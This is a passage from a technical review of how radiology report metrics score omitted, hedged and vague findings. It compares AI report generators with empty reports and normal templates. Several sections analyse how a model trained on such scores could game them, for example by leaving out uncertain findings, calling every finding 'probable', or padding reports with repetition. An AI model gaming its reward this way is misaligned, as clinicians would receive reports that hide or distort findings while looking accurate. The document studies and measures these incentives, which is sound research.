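| None | undefined | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Surest only | **0.90** | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | **1.10** |
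| Two surest | 0.75 | **0.79** | 0.43 | **0.80** | 1.30 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.30** | 1.20 | 2.40 |

A model with the same knowledge should write three different reports, depending on the score. When w is 2, a report that states everything is penalized more than an empty one.

### How RadMatch counts errors

RadMatch, the metric that Corbière and colleagues developed, makes it possible to compare real models with an empty report because it counts errors and separates missed findings from unsupported ones. It works in three stages, using an openly available language model (Gemma 4 31B) as the judge.

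The judge first splits the draft and the reference separately into findings. For each one, it records whether the finding is normal or abnormal, its side, any change since an earlier scan, any measurements, and one of four levels of clinical significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The level of a normal finding depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected an embolism, and routine if it answers no clinical question.

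Next, the judge matches findings that describe the same abnormality in the same organ. One finding can match several, so "bilateral pleural effusions" matches a left and a right effusion listed separately. Findings that disagree can also match. For example, "moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form one matched pair with one error. A cruder method might count them as both an omission and an unsupported finding.

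Finally, fixed rules and the judge grade each matched pair on ten attributes, such as location, severity and diagnosis. A difference is major if it would change how doctors manage the patient. A match with a major difference counts as an error, as do omissions and unsupported abnormal findings. Leaving out a routine normal statement carries no penalty, because radiologists differ in how many of these they write. The main score is the number of errors rated notable or worse per report, which Corbière and colleagues call significant errors.

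In the four-sentence example, the misplaced opacity matches the reference's opacity but is on the wrong side, a major error. This counts as one significant error if the opacity is at least notable. Deleting the opacity also results in one error, an omission, so the deletion that raised RadFact's precision doesn't lower the error count here. Padding the report with repeated sentences barely changes the count either.

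There is still an incentive to leave out uncertain findings. An unsupported finding counts as much as a miss, so w is 1 and the threshold is 50%. In practice it is somewhat higher, because a real finding described wrongly also counts as an error. If the model gets an important detail wrong in a share d of the real findings it states, stating a finding reduces the expected number of errors only when p exceeds 1/(2 − d). The five best CT models on one abdominal dataset gave the right diagnosis for 64% to 82% of the significant findings they described, so mistakes in diagnosis alone would put their thresholds at 55% to 61%.

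### Does the count match radiologists' judgment?

Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with radiologists' error counts on three sets of chest X-ray reports and one set of CT reports. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They also asked the same judge directly how many significant errors a report contains.

| Test set | RadMatch | Best earlier metric | Simple question | Between radiologists |
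|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 | not given |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

RadMatch agrees with radiologists better than the earlier metrics do, but the simple question does about as well. The three stages are useful mainly because they leave a record that a person can check and show which errors are missed findings.

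Part of the agreement also comes from comparing reports on different patients. On ReXVal, just counting a draft's words gives a tau of 0.59, since longer drafts tend to have more errors. Schwartz and colleagues found nearly the same link with length (0.55) in the same data, so they compared only reports on the same X-ray. When Corbière and colleagues restricted comparisons in a similar way on RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON, a metric that weights errors by clinical significance, shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

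Three radiologists also checked RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and agreed that 93.6% of the counted errors were errors of some kind. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant, they kept 75, lowered 21 to insignificant and dismissed 4. They raised 10 others from insignificant to significant. In 88% of studies, the corrected count was within one error of the original. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions, which probably made them more likely to agree. Still, the count seems good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of reports, although RadMatch tends to rate minor errors as significant.

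### Models against silence

Corbière and colleagues scored ten chest X-ray models and thirteen CT models alongside two reports that don't depend on the image. One is an empty report, which contains no claims and so misses every finding. The other is a normal template, built separately for each dataset from normal reports in its training data. For MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital chest X-rays, the template is based on the most common findings section among the normal reports. A radiologist might start from such a template and edit it, so a useful model's reports should at least contain fewer errors than the template.

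| Dataset | Empty report | Normal template | Model with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.08 (CheXagent-2) |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.37 (MAIRA-2) |
| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 3.16 | 2.98 | 2.19 (MAIRA-2) |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.09 | 2.11 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-CHAT) |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.40 | 5.34 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) |
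| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) |

*Significant errors per report; lower is better.*

On MIMIC-CXR, three of the ten models do better than the normal template, including MAIRA-2 with 2.28 errors. But Lingshu-32B (3.01) and MedGemma 27B (3.31) have more errors than an empty report. On IU-Xray, where most patients are healthy, no model is statistically better than the template. The CheXpert Plus test has only 62 studies, so small differences there mean little.

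The CT results are much worse. The thirteen models produced 41 sets of reports across the four datasets, since not every model ran on every dataset. Of these, 38 were statistically worse than the template, one was level with it, and two, both on CT-RATE, were better.

On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT correctly reported 24.5% of the significant findings, compared with 1.0% for the template, yet the two had almost the same error count. The model missed 1.27 fewer findings per report than the template but added 1.31 unsupported or misstated ones. A radiologist might well value the two drafts differently, since the model's draft contains far more leads to follow up.

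Many of the unsupported findings had little to do with the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE scans whose reference report mentions it and in 49% of the scans whose reference report doesn't. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. The model Merlin reported a removed uterus in 86% of the Merlin-CT patients whose reference report describes a prostate. Deleting claims like these would lower the error count and make the reports more accurate, so not every improvement in score from leaving findings out is gaming.

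If a model had accurate probabilities that each of its findings would match the reference, it could leave out every finding below the threshold and make no more errors on average than an empty report. A model that makes more errors than an empty report must be stating many findings below the threshold.

Several features of the test count against the models:

- Of the 41 CT runs, 27 used models on datasets they had not been trained on, and all 27 lost to the template. Among the other 14, 11 lost.
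- The models did not receive earlier scans, but RadMatch can penalize them for not saying that a finding is new or worse. Forgiving these errors changes one result: nnFoundationViT then beats the template on Merlin-CT by 0.08 errors per report.
- RadMatch treats a finding that the radiologist didn't record as absent. For the best run to tie with the template, 3% of its unsupported findings would have to be acceptable on Merlin-CT, 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM. If they were real findings that the radiologist had missed, about half as many would be enough, because the template would have missed them too.

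The Merlin-CT result is thus practically a tie, while the results on CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM would survive a fair number of incomplete references.

### How much an unsupported finding should cost

Corbière and colleagues also recalculated the CT comparison with different values of w, multiplying the number of unsupported findings in each report by w before adding the number of misses. The middle column below gives the threshold from the earlier formula for each w.

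| Cost of an unsupported finding (w) | State a finding if p exceeds | CT runs that beat the template, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 |

Even when an unsupported finding counts a quarter as much as a miss, most runs still lose to the template. Seven of them would lose at any value of w, because they miss at least as much as the template and also add unsupported findings.

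The chest X-ray results depend on w too. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 averages 1.45 misses and 0.63 unsupported findings per report, and the template averages 2.48 and 0.05. CheXagent-2 does better than the template when w is below about 1.8. MAIRA-2, with 1.65 misses and 0.63 unsupported findings, does better only when w is below about 1.4. A hospital that considered a false alarm twice as bad as a miss would prefer the template to every model in the test.

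These calculations keep the reports fixed. A developer would presumably make the model more cautious if they knew w was 2, and let it report more if they knew w was 0.25, so the table understates how well models tuned to those values could do.

There is no single correct value for w. A false report of a mass can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and a missed mass can delay cancer treatment, but many unsupported findings are less serious. In the CT reports that Corbière and colleagues seeded with errors, radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings they noticed as insignificant. On the same reports, RadMatch counted 1.15 significant errors on average, and the radiologists counted 0.77. If the extra errors are mostly harmless additions, equal weighting over-penalizes models that report many findings.

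### Do other metrics favor silence?

Like RadMatch, GREEN and RadGraph-F1 rank the template highly. Both put it first on three of the four CT datasets. On the other, Merlin-CT, GREEN ranks it fourth of eleven and RadGraph-F1 ranks it third. F1 scores based on disease labels put it last wherever Corbière and colleagues computed them, as the earlier thresholds would suggest. A report that states no disease has no correct disease labels, so its F1 is zero however many false alarms it avoids.

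Schwartz and colleagues ran a related test on 150 chest X-rays, comparing an empty report with MAIRA-2's draft and counting ties as half a win. The empty report's win rate was 6.7% under RadGraph-F1, 10.7% under GREEN, 21.0% under CheXbert F1 and 54.7% under CRIMSON. CRIMSON was also the best of the general metrics in their main ReXVal comparison, ordering 76.9% of report pairs correctly. A metric can therefore rank complete reports well and still score an empty report above a typical draft. Tests of agreement with radiologists are unlikely to reveal this, because they rarely include empty reports.

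### Have models learned to leave findings out?

The template comparison shows how well a report can score when it leaves findings out, but it is not evidence that models exploit this. Most of the CT models scored worse than the template because they stated too many unsupported findings. A model that had learned to game an error count by omitting findings would have stated few unsupported ones and scored close to the template.

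Ordinary training is enough to make some models drift towards normal-sounding reports. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) studied four CT models and found that they wrote nearly the same few reports for many patients, a problem the paper calls template collapse. The models had learned by predicting the next word of radiologists' reports, with no factuality score as a reward. Most findings are absent from any given scan, and a small abnormality takes up a tiny part of a large 3D image. A model can therefore predict most of the words well by learning standard normal phrases, and it gains little from finding the abnormality.

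CT-CHAT, one of the four, had a precision of 0.493 and a recall of 0.164 on 18 disease labels. So about half of what it reported was right, but it missed most of what was there. The problem was worst for rare findings. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured recall separately for the rarest and the most common quarter of the labels:

| Model | Recall, rarest findings | Recall, most common findings |
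|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.035 | 0.207 |
| HULU-Med | 0.058 | 0.300 |
| Reg2RG | 0.088 | 0.195 |
| SAMF | 0.000 | 0.187 |

SAMF reported none of the rarest findings, yet it had the highest score on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues then built CLarGen, a system that detects diseases first and passes the results to a separate language model, which writes the report. Its recall was 0.646 overall and 0.628 for the rarest findings, but its ROUGE-L score was lower than that of three of the four other models. Part of its advantage in recall comes from training its detector on the same kind of labels that the evaluation uses, but the contrast still shows that word overlap has little to do with detection.

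CLarGen's precision was 0.405, so it made more false claims than correct ones. That matters under an error count with equal costs, where each correct finding removes one miss and each false one adds an error. A system then beats an empty report only if its precision is above 50%. CLarGen, the best of the five by F1 (0.486, against at most 0.194 for the others), would probably lose to silence on such a count. (The figures are averages over labels, so this is approximate.)

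Ordinary training can produce sparse, normal-sounding reports, so these alone are not evidence of reward hacking. Better evidence would be a drop in findings per report as the reward rises during training, as in the run with a RadGraph-F1 reward described below.

### When caution is the right choice

Users may want a model to leave out doubtful findings. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, argue that the right balance between precision and recall depends on the purpose of the exam. Screening favors high recall, so that few abnormalities are missed, while a diagnostic test may favor high precision, to avoid false alarms.

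One chest X-ray model lets users adjust the balance between precision and recall without retraining. The clinical part of its reward is λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall, computed from CheXbert's 14 labels. During training, λ varies randomly between 0 and 1, and the model receives its current value as an input, so it learns a range of behaviors. Like GRPO, the training method compares rewards within a group, here of five reports per image.

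As Chen and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1, precision increased and recall fell, as intended. F1 was highest at λ = 0.3, where recall has more weight than precision. The thresholds explain why precision and recall moved in these directions. If a model states about as many findings as the references contain, one more finding raises the reward when its probability exceeds λ times the current precision. At λ = 1 this is the precision-only rule, under which the model should state only its most probable finding, and at λ = 0 it should state every finding.

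Two versions of the model show how much the choice of score matters. One used the clinical reward without the group comparison, and the other used both. The last column is calculated from each version's precision and recall, with each miss and each false claim counted as one error.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Errors per 100 findings in the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reward only | 0.590 | 0.330 | 0.423 | 90 |
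| Clinical reward and group comparison | 0.505 | 0.656 | 0.571 | 99 |
| Empty report | undefined | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The second version has a clearly better F1 and finds twice as many abnormalities, but it makes more errors than the first and barely fewer than an empty report. Both rankings are valid: the second version looks more useful for screening, while a department with no time to follow up false alarms might choose the first.

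When an explicit setting like λ controls a model's caution, users can see that the model is in a high-precision mode and know that a finding missing from the report may still be present. They have no such setting to check if the model became cautious because of its reward.

The control has limits. CheXbert labels a finding reported as absent differently from one never mentioned, but Chen and colleagues counted both as negative, so the reward is the same for "no effusion" as for not mentioning effusions. No radiologists checked the reports, and the score they used to evaluate the model comes from the same labels as its reward.

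### Scoring omissions from the image

RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' reference-free metric, scores omissions by comparing the draft with the image. A vision-language model estimates the probability of each of 69 findings by answering whether the finding is present and, separately, whether it is absent. Averaging the two answers reduces the effect of any tendency to answer yes. A second image model writes five free-form descriptions of the X-ray, and RadRef raises the probability of findings that it mentions repeatedly.

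If b is the resulting probability, the draft scores b − 3/4 for stating the finding, 1/4 − b for denying it and 0 for not mentioning it. RadRef then weights the findings by their relevance to the reason for the exam and by the image model's certainty. It divides the total by roughly the best score possible for that X-ray, so a draft that leaves out a clearly visible finding scores lower than it could have.

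Stating a finding raises the expected score only when b is above 75%, the same threshold as for an error count that weights an unsupported finding three times as heavily as a miss. For an effusion with a probability of 70%, the expected score is −0.05 for stating it, 0 for leaving it out and −0.45 for denying it. RadRef therefore strongly discourages false reassurance but still favors leaving out a finding that is probably there.

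On omissions, RadRef did as well as the best reference-based metrics. It ordered 70.2% of ReXVal report pairs correctly by the number of omitted findings, compared with 68.7% for CRIMSON, 68.5% for GREEN and 55.8% for RadFact, which was not clearly better than chance. Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark omissions in 100 AI-written reports and the 100 radiologists' reports on the same X-rays. For ranking the two reports on each X-ray by omissions, RadRef's tau with the radiologists' average was 0.295, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.47. The two radiologists' tau with each other was 0.386, as even experts often disagree about what a report should have mentioned.

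An empty report scores exactly zero under RadRef, so any report with a negative score ranks below a blank page. In a set of 500 X-rays, 26.0% of MAIRA-2's reports and 23.4% of radiologists' reports scored below zero. It is unlikely that a blank page would have been better than nearly a quarter of the radiologists' reports. Errors by the image model probably account for many of the negative scores, since switching to another image model changed the share of reports below zero by 15.4 percentage points. A model trained on this score could avoid those penalties by leaving out findings, even where the radiologist was right to report them.

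## How hedged and vague wording fares under automatic checks

Instead of omitting an uncertain finding, a model can hedge with words like "possible" or "may represent", or be vague and leave out the side, size or diagnosis. Both make the sentence logically weaker. "Right lower zone opacity" entails "possible opacity at a lung base", but the second doesn't entail the first, because it would also be true if the opacity were on the left or turned out to be nothing.

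### What one-way entailment rewards

In the four-sentence example, the model put the opacity on the wrong side and scored 3/4 for both logical precision and logical recall. If it writes "possible opacity at a lung base" instead, the reference entails all four of its sentences, and precision rises to 4/4. Recall stays at 3/4 because nothing in the draft entails an opacity in the right lower zone. F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.86, the same gain as if the model had deleted the sentence.

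Some of that gain is deserved, since a reader who checks both lung bases will find the opacity and a reader who checks only the left one won't. But if the model had named the correct side, making the sentence vague would have left precision at 4/4 and cut recall from 4/4 to 3/4. In general, if the judge reasons correctly, weakening a claim can never lower precision or raise recall.

A score based on precision alone therefore favors the weakest sentence that still counts as a finding, whereas F1 can favor a more specific one. Suppose the model correctly detects an opacity in one of the lower zones, and its guess about the side is right with probability q. Naming the side gives an expected F1 of 0.75 + 0.25q, against 0.86 for the vague sentence, so naming a side scores better whenever q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Even a random choice between left and right has a slightly higher expected F1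 (0.875) than saying that the side is unclear, though a radiologist would not want the report to guess.

A model gains less from vague wording when the sentence has a box. Unlike the original sentence, the vague one passes the entailment test, so RadFact compares its box in the left lung, and grounding precision falls from 1/1 to 1/2. Spatial precision stays at 1/2. The model gets the full benefit only if it also drops the box, which raises both scores to 1/1.

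For hedges alone, with the location left unchanged, the logic gives these results:

| Reference | Draft | Credit in precision | Credit in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opacity" | "possible opacity" | yes | no |
| "possible opacity" | "opacity" | no | yes |
| "possible opacity" | "possible opacity" | yes | yes |
| no mention of an opacity | "possible opacity" | no | nothing to test |

The second row shows the opposite of hedging: a model that states a radiologist's doubtful finding as certain loses precision but keeps its recall. The last row shows that an invented finding still fails when it is hedged. Softer wording helps only when something in the reference implies the softened sentence.

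### How RadFact's judge treats doubt

In practice, a language model applies this logic. In RadFact's system message, Bannur and colleagues ask the model whether a statement about the X-ray is true, given the reference report. Neither the message nor the two worked examples printed in their paper mention hedges. The closest example, "persistent consolidation", concerns a missing detail rather than a doubtful one.

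The judge could depart from the logic in two ways. In ordinary speech, "possible opacity" suggests that the writer isn't sure, so a judge might not mark it as true when the radiologist was sure. Hedging would then lower precision as well as recall. Or the judge might ignore the hedge and treat "possible opacity" and "opacity" as the same claim, in which case hedging would lower neither precision nor recall.

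*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gives some evidence about Llama3-70B-Instruct, the judge that RadFact uses, but from general-knowledge questions rather than radiology. The experiment added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to GPT-4's answers without changing their content, then had several judges grade them against a reference answer. Llama3-70B accepted 94.8% of correct answers when they had no hedge and 91.8% when they had one. The smaller Llama3-8B dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%. On a second set of answers, from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the drop was 1.5 points for the 70B model and 25.8 points for the 8B model.

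So RadFact's judge probably ignores most hedges, at least when it checks a hedged statement against an unhedged reference. This is the precision check, where the logic also gives credit. If the judge treats hedges the same way when it checks recall, softening a correct claim lowers the score much less than the table suggests, but the experiment didn't test that. The result for the 8B model matters for training, where developers have a reason to choose a small, fast judge. With such a judge, the same written rule could lower the score for a hedge that logically should carry no penalty.

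### Doubt that disappears before scoring

Some hedges are removed before a report is judged. RadFact works on lists of single-finding sentences, so a narrative report has to be converted first. Bannur and colleagues use GPT-4 for this and instruct it to exclude "clinical speculation or interpretation". Their worked example cuts the clause "which may indicate diffuse bronchopneumonia" from a sentence about diffuse opacities.

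Bannur and colleagues measured the effect on the MIMIC-CXR validation reports by running CheXbert before and after the conversion. The converted reports kept 96.2% of the cardiomegaly labels and 91.2% of the atelectasis labels, but only 3.4% of the pneumonia labels. They expected the low pneumonia figure because pneumonia is an interpretation of the image and radiologists often phrase it speculatively. However, the comparison counts CheXbert's "uncertain" label as negative, so the 3.4% refers to reports that CheXbert had labeled positive for pneumonia. The conversion apparently removes many fairly confident diagnoses too.

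In narrative reports, then, "may represent pneumonia" usually doesn't affect the score, whether it is right or wrong. For grounded reports, the references in GR-Bench went through the same conversion when Bannur and colleagues built the dataset, but a model writes its draft directly as a list. A speculative diagnosis in the draft would therefore usually have no counterpart in the reference, and would count against precision even if the radiologist had originally made the same suggestion.

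A rewriting step can also make a hedged statement more certain without deleting the hedge. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase 800 sentences from MIMIC-CXR findings sections, half of them chosen because they contained a marker of doubt. Another language model judged that between 24% and 38% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Across this and the study's other rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 rewrote it to say that the disease was the cause.

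The exact rates depend on judging which of two texts is more certain. The 129 human annotators agreed only weakly on this, although the judge model matched their consensus better than the average annotator did. Belem and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, not the splitting of reports into findings. Still, a check that rewrites a draft before scoring it may penalize a model for an unhedged claim it never made.

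### CheXbert's "uncertain" label

CheXbert assigns each observation one of four labels: positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. F1 is calculated from binary labels, so developers have to merge the four into positive and negative. They normally count "not mentioned" as negative, but they can count "uncertain" as either, and that choice determines how much credit a hedged statement gets.

If uncertain findings count as negative, as in MAIRA-2's published scores, "possible pneumonia" scores the same as not mentioning pneumonia. It gets no credit when the reference is positive and no penalty when the reference is negative. A model could put "possible" in front of every disease it was unsure about and score the same as if it had left them all out. If uncertain findings count as positive, "possible pneumonia" scores the same as "pneumonia", so adding or dropping the hedge doesn't change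 the score.

The convention also changes the references, and for some findings it changes them drastically. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, worked with Lunguage, a dataset of 1,473 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR in which every finding has a label of definitive or tentative. The last two columns of this table follow from their counts:

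| Finding | Share of mentions that are tentative | Positives if tentative counts as negative | Positives if tentative counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 48.7% | 32 | 246 |
| Atelectasis | 37.8% | 408 | 663 |
| Pulmonary edema | 16.5% | 264 | 366 |
| Consolidation | 15.9% | 90 | 167 |
| Pleural effusion | 13.8% | 497 | 683 |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.2% | 308 | 315 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.2% | 43 | 54 |

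CheXbert's own labels would differ somewhat, but the pattern should be similar. The choice of convention hardly matters for cardiomegaly, but for pneumonia, 7% of mentions are positive under one convention and 56% under the other. By the F1 rule from the previous section, a model with an F1 of 0.5 should state any finding with more than a 25% chance of being in the reference. So if the only evidence were that the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia, the model should leave it out under the first convention and state it under the second.

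Counting every tentative mention of a finding as positive is also a problem, because many of them suggest that the finding is more likely absent than present. Rabaey and colleagues estimate the probability that each tentative mention conveys, using a method described below. For pneumonia, the estimates average 0.42 and range from 0.10 to 0.87, but a single "uncertain" label groups all of these mentions together.

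### Adding hedged findings to a report

A model might also add hedged findings to its draft to guard against missing something. Corbière and colleagues tested this when checking whether padding can game RadMatch. They padded each of the 200 candidate reports in ReXVal in three ways: repeating the whole report, adding five generic normal statements, or adding three hedged abnormal statements. They then scored the results with RadMatch and GREEN.

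| Padding | Change in RadMatch errors per report | Change in GREEN score |
|---|---|---|
| Report repeated | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Five normal statements | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | +2.33 | −0.32 |

*More errors are worse under RadMatch; a higher score is better under GREEN.*

Both metrics penalize the hedged additions heavily. RadMatch counted about 78% of them as errors, and the rest presumably matched something in the reference. The added errors raised the average from about 1.5 per report to 3.8. GREEN's score fell by about as much as its formula implies, since three more errors would lower the four-sentence draft's score from 0.75 to 3/7, or about 0.43.

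Repetition was the only padding that raised a score, and only under GREEN. RadMatch's count didn't change for 94.5% of the reports padded this way, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again.

The hedged padding also weakened the metrics' agreement with radiologists' error counts, from a Kendall's tau of 0.80 to 0.52 for RadMatch and from 0.62 to 0.23 for GREEN. This isn't necessarily a fault in the metrics, since the radiologists counted errors in the unpadded reports.

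The test shows what happens when a model adds doubtful, mostly unsupported findings. It doesn't cover a model that softens a claim already in its report, for example by changing "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia". How that change affects the score depends on whether the metric grades certainty.

The wording of a hedge also affects the error count. RadMatch's instructions classify "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as an abnormal finding and "pneumonia unlikely" as a normal one. If the reference doesn't mention pneumonia, only the first counts as an error, because it is an unsupported finding. If the reference does report pneumonia, "pneumonia unlikely" counts as one error, the same as not mentioning it. A model could therefore add "unlikely" statements about any number of diseases without raising its error count, although a reader might take them as evidence that the model had checked for those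 diseases.

### Grading certainty directly

RadMatch is unusual in treating certainty as something to grade. When a finding in the draft matches one in the reference, the judge places both on a ladder of wording. From most to least certain, the rungs are:

- "consistent with" or "diagnostic of", with plain statements treated as equally certain
- "probably" or "suspicious for"
- "possibly", "may represent" or "cannot be excluded"
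- "less likely"
- "unlikely" or "no definite"
- absent

A one-rung difference is considered minor, and only major differences, of two or more rungs, count as errors. Unlike entailment, the rule applies in both directions, so changing a radiologist's "may reflect pulmonary hypertension" to "diagnostic of pulmonary hypertension" is as much an error as the reverse. The rule is stricter for critical findings, where any hedge on the reference's statement makes the match incorrect. For example, if the doctor ordered a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism, "no definite pulmonary embolism" doesn't match "no pulmonary embolism".

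Applied to pneumonia below the critical level, the ladder gives these error counts:

| Draft | Reference: "pneumonia" | Reference: "probable pneumonia" | Reference: "possible pneumonia" | Reference: no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "probable pneumonia" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "possible pneumonia" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no mention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Probable pneumonia" never scores worse than "pneumonia" and sometimes scores better, so a model trained on this count would score best by calling every such finding probable. This is like drawing a wide box that covers two candidate regions, because in both cases a tolerance meant to forgive small differences also makes the middle position safe. The table is derived from the rules, and no one has reported a model that learned to hedge this way. The stricter rule for critical findings prevents it where a misleading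 hedge would do the most harm.

A metric that doesn't grade certainty separately is unlikely to detect errors of certainty. In the CT reports that Corbière and colleagues seeded with errors, these made up 14% of the errors that radiologists logged, more than any other type except invented findings. The two radiologists who read each report agreed fairly well on the number of certainty errors (tau 0.59). But the correlation between that number and a metric's overall score was 0.09 for GREEN, 0.06 for RadMatch, 0.01 for CRIMSON and −0.05 for RadFact, none of them distinguishable from zero.

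This is a hard test, since an overall score reflects every kind of error and only 40 of the 100 studies had candidates that differed in certainty errors. RadMatch's separate certainty grades might do better, but Corbière and colleagues didn't score them on this test. Training usually uses one overall number as the reward, though, and these results suggest that this number would barely change if a model's wording became more or less certain.

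### From phrases to probabilities

A finer scale would assign a number to each hedge. Earlier researchers asked experts to rate phrases one at a time, but the ratings varied widely. Rabaey and colleagues instead asked an easier question, which of two sentences expresses more certainty, and built a ranking from the answers.

A language model extracted the words that expressed doubt from the 2,066 tentative findings in Lunguage. Forty-two phrases occurred at least ten times. The most common was "or" (373 times), because radiologists often list alternative explanations, followed by "likely" and "may". Four language models then each compared every pair of phrases ten times, in real sentences with the name of the finding hidden, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in competitive games, turned the wins and losses into a rating for each phrase.

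"Most likely" came out on top, with a rating of 43.4, and "less likely" came last, with 7.1. Two radiologists read examples of these two phrases and put the probability that the finding was present at 0.84 and 0.17 on average. An S-shaped curve through those two points converts any other rating r into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 (r − 24.89)))

To score a new sentence, the models compare it with similarly rated phrases until its position among them stabilizes. The score therefore depends on the context as well as the hedging phrase. For example, "probably pneumonia given patient history" doesn't mean quite the same as "probably pneumonia".

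Six clinicians checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with it on 66% to 86% of them. The order is fairly reliable, but the probabilities are less so because they rest on only two radiologists. Placing a sentence in the ranking costs about 4.5 cents, so scoring a thousand drafts with one hedged finding each would cost $45. That is affordable for an evaluation but adds up in a training run.

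Rabaey and colleagues built the scale to label reports, but it could also be used in a reward. One standard approach is a squared penalty. If the wording conveys a probability s, the penalty is (1 − s)² when the finding is present and s² when it is absent. For a finding that is truly 60% likely, the expected penalty is 0.40 for a flat claim, 0.60 for leaving it out, about 0.30 for "most likely" and 0.24 for a phrase that conveys exactly 60%. The expected penalty is always lowest when the wording matches the real probability, so hedging everything is a poor strategy. For a finding that is 95% likely, the same 60% phrase has an expected penalty of 0.17, against 0.05 for a flat claim.

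Computing such a reward requires knowing whether the finding is present, but the radiologist's report may contain only a hedge. The fallback is to compare the probability the draft gives the finding with the probability the reference report gives it, which rewards a model for matching the radiologist's uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is unjustified.

### Why radiologists hedge

Much hedging in real reports is deliberate. Rabaey and colleagues point out that radiologists use it to show the referring doctor how far to rely on a finding. An X-ray may show an opacity clearly without settling whether the cause is infection, fluid or a partly collapsed lung, and the doctor who knows the patient's symptoms may be better able to decide. Sometimes the image limits what the radiologist can say. One report in Lunguage describes slight blunting at the edges of the lungs, attributes it to overlying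 soft tissue and adds that a trace of fluid is difficult to exclude. Saying that fluid was definitely present or absent would be less accurate.

Some hedging is only a matter of style. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hedging among the ways radiologists' reports differ without much change in meaning. One radiologist writes "worrisome for" and another "concerning for", or one writes "consistent with" and another "likely represents", with about the same confidence. RadMatch's ladder puts the last two phrases on neighboring rungs. RadMatch allows a one-rung difference for most findings, but for a critical finding this difference in style counts as an error. Removing the tolerance to stop models from calling everything "probable" would make it count as an error for every finding.

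A high rate of hedging is not in itself evidence of gaming. Radiologists hedge about half of their mentions of pneumonia and 1% of their mentions of pneumothorax, so a model with similar rates may have learned when an X-ray is inconclusive. A model that hedged equally often on both findings would be more suspicious.

The better test is to compare how often hedged and flatly stated findings are actually present. Hedging is calibrated and useful to a reader if findings reported as "possible" are present less often than those stated flatly, and about as often as the wording implies. If both kinds are present equally often, the hedges are uninformative, and a rise in hedging during training would point to reward hacking. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) includes a calibration analysis for each type of finding.

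## A model trained to look again when uncertain

When UR²-MLLM, a chest X-ray model from 2026, writes a doubtful sentence such as "the cardiac silhouette appears enlarged", it draws a box around the region and examines that part of the image again before continuing. Its developers wanted it to imitate radiologists, who return to suspicious areas as they read. During reinforcement learning, the share of cases with a second look doubled, and two common hedges became roughly twice as frequent.

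### Three training stages

The developers started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose vision-language model. They took much of their method from *CURV* (2025), which trained the same base model to express uncertainty and explain its reasoning, but not to look again.

In stage 1, the model learned to draw boxes around regions that radiologists had described with doubt. The training data contained 101,457 X-rays and about 543,000 boxes. A language model picked out the doubtful phrases in the reports, and the boxes came from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that marks anatomical regions on the same X-rays. Each box therefore shows the region a finding belongs to, such as the left lung, not the finding itself.

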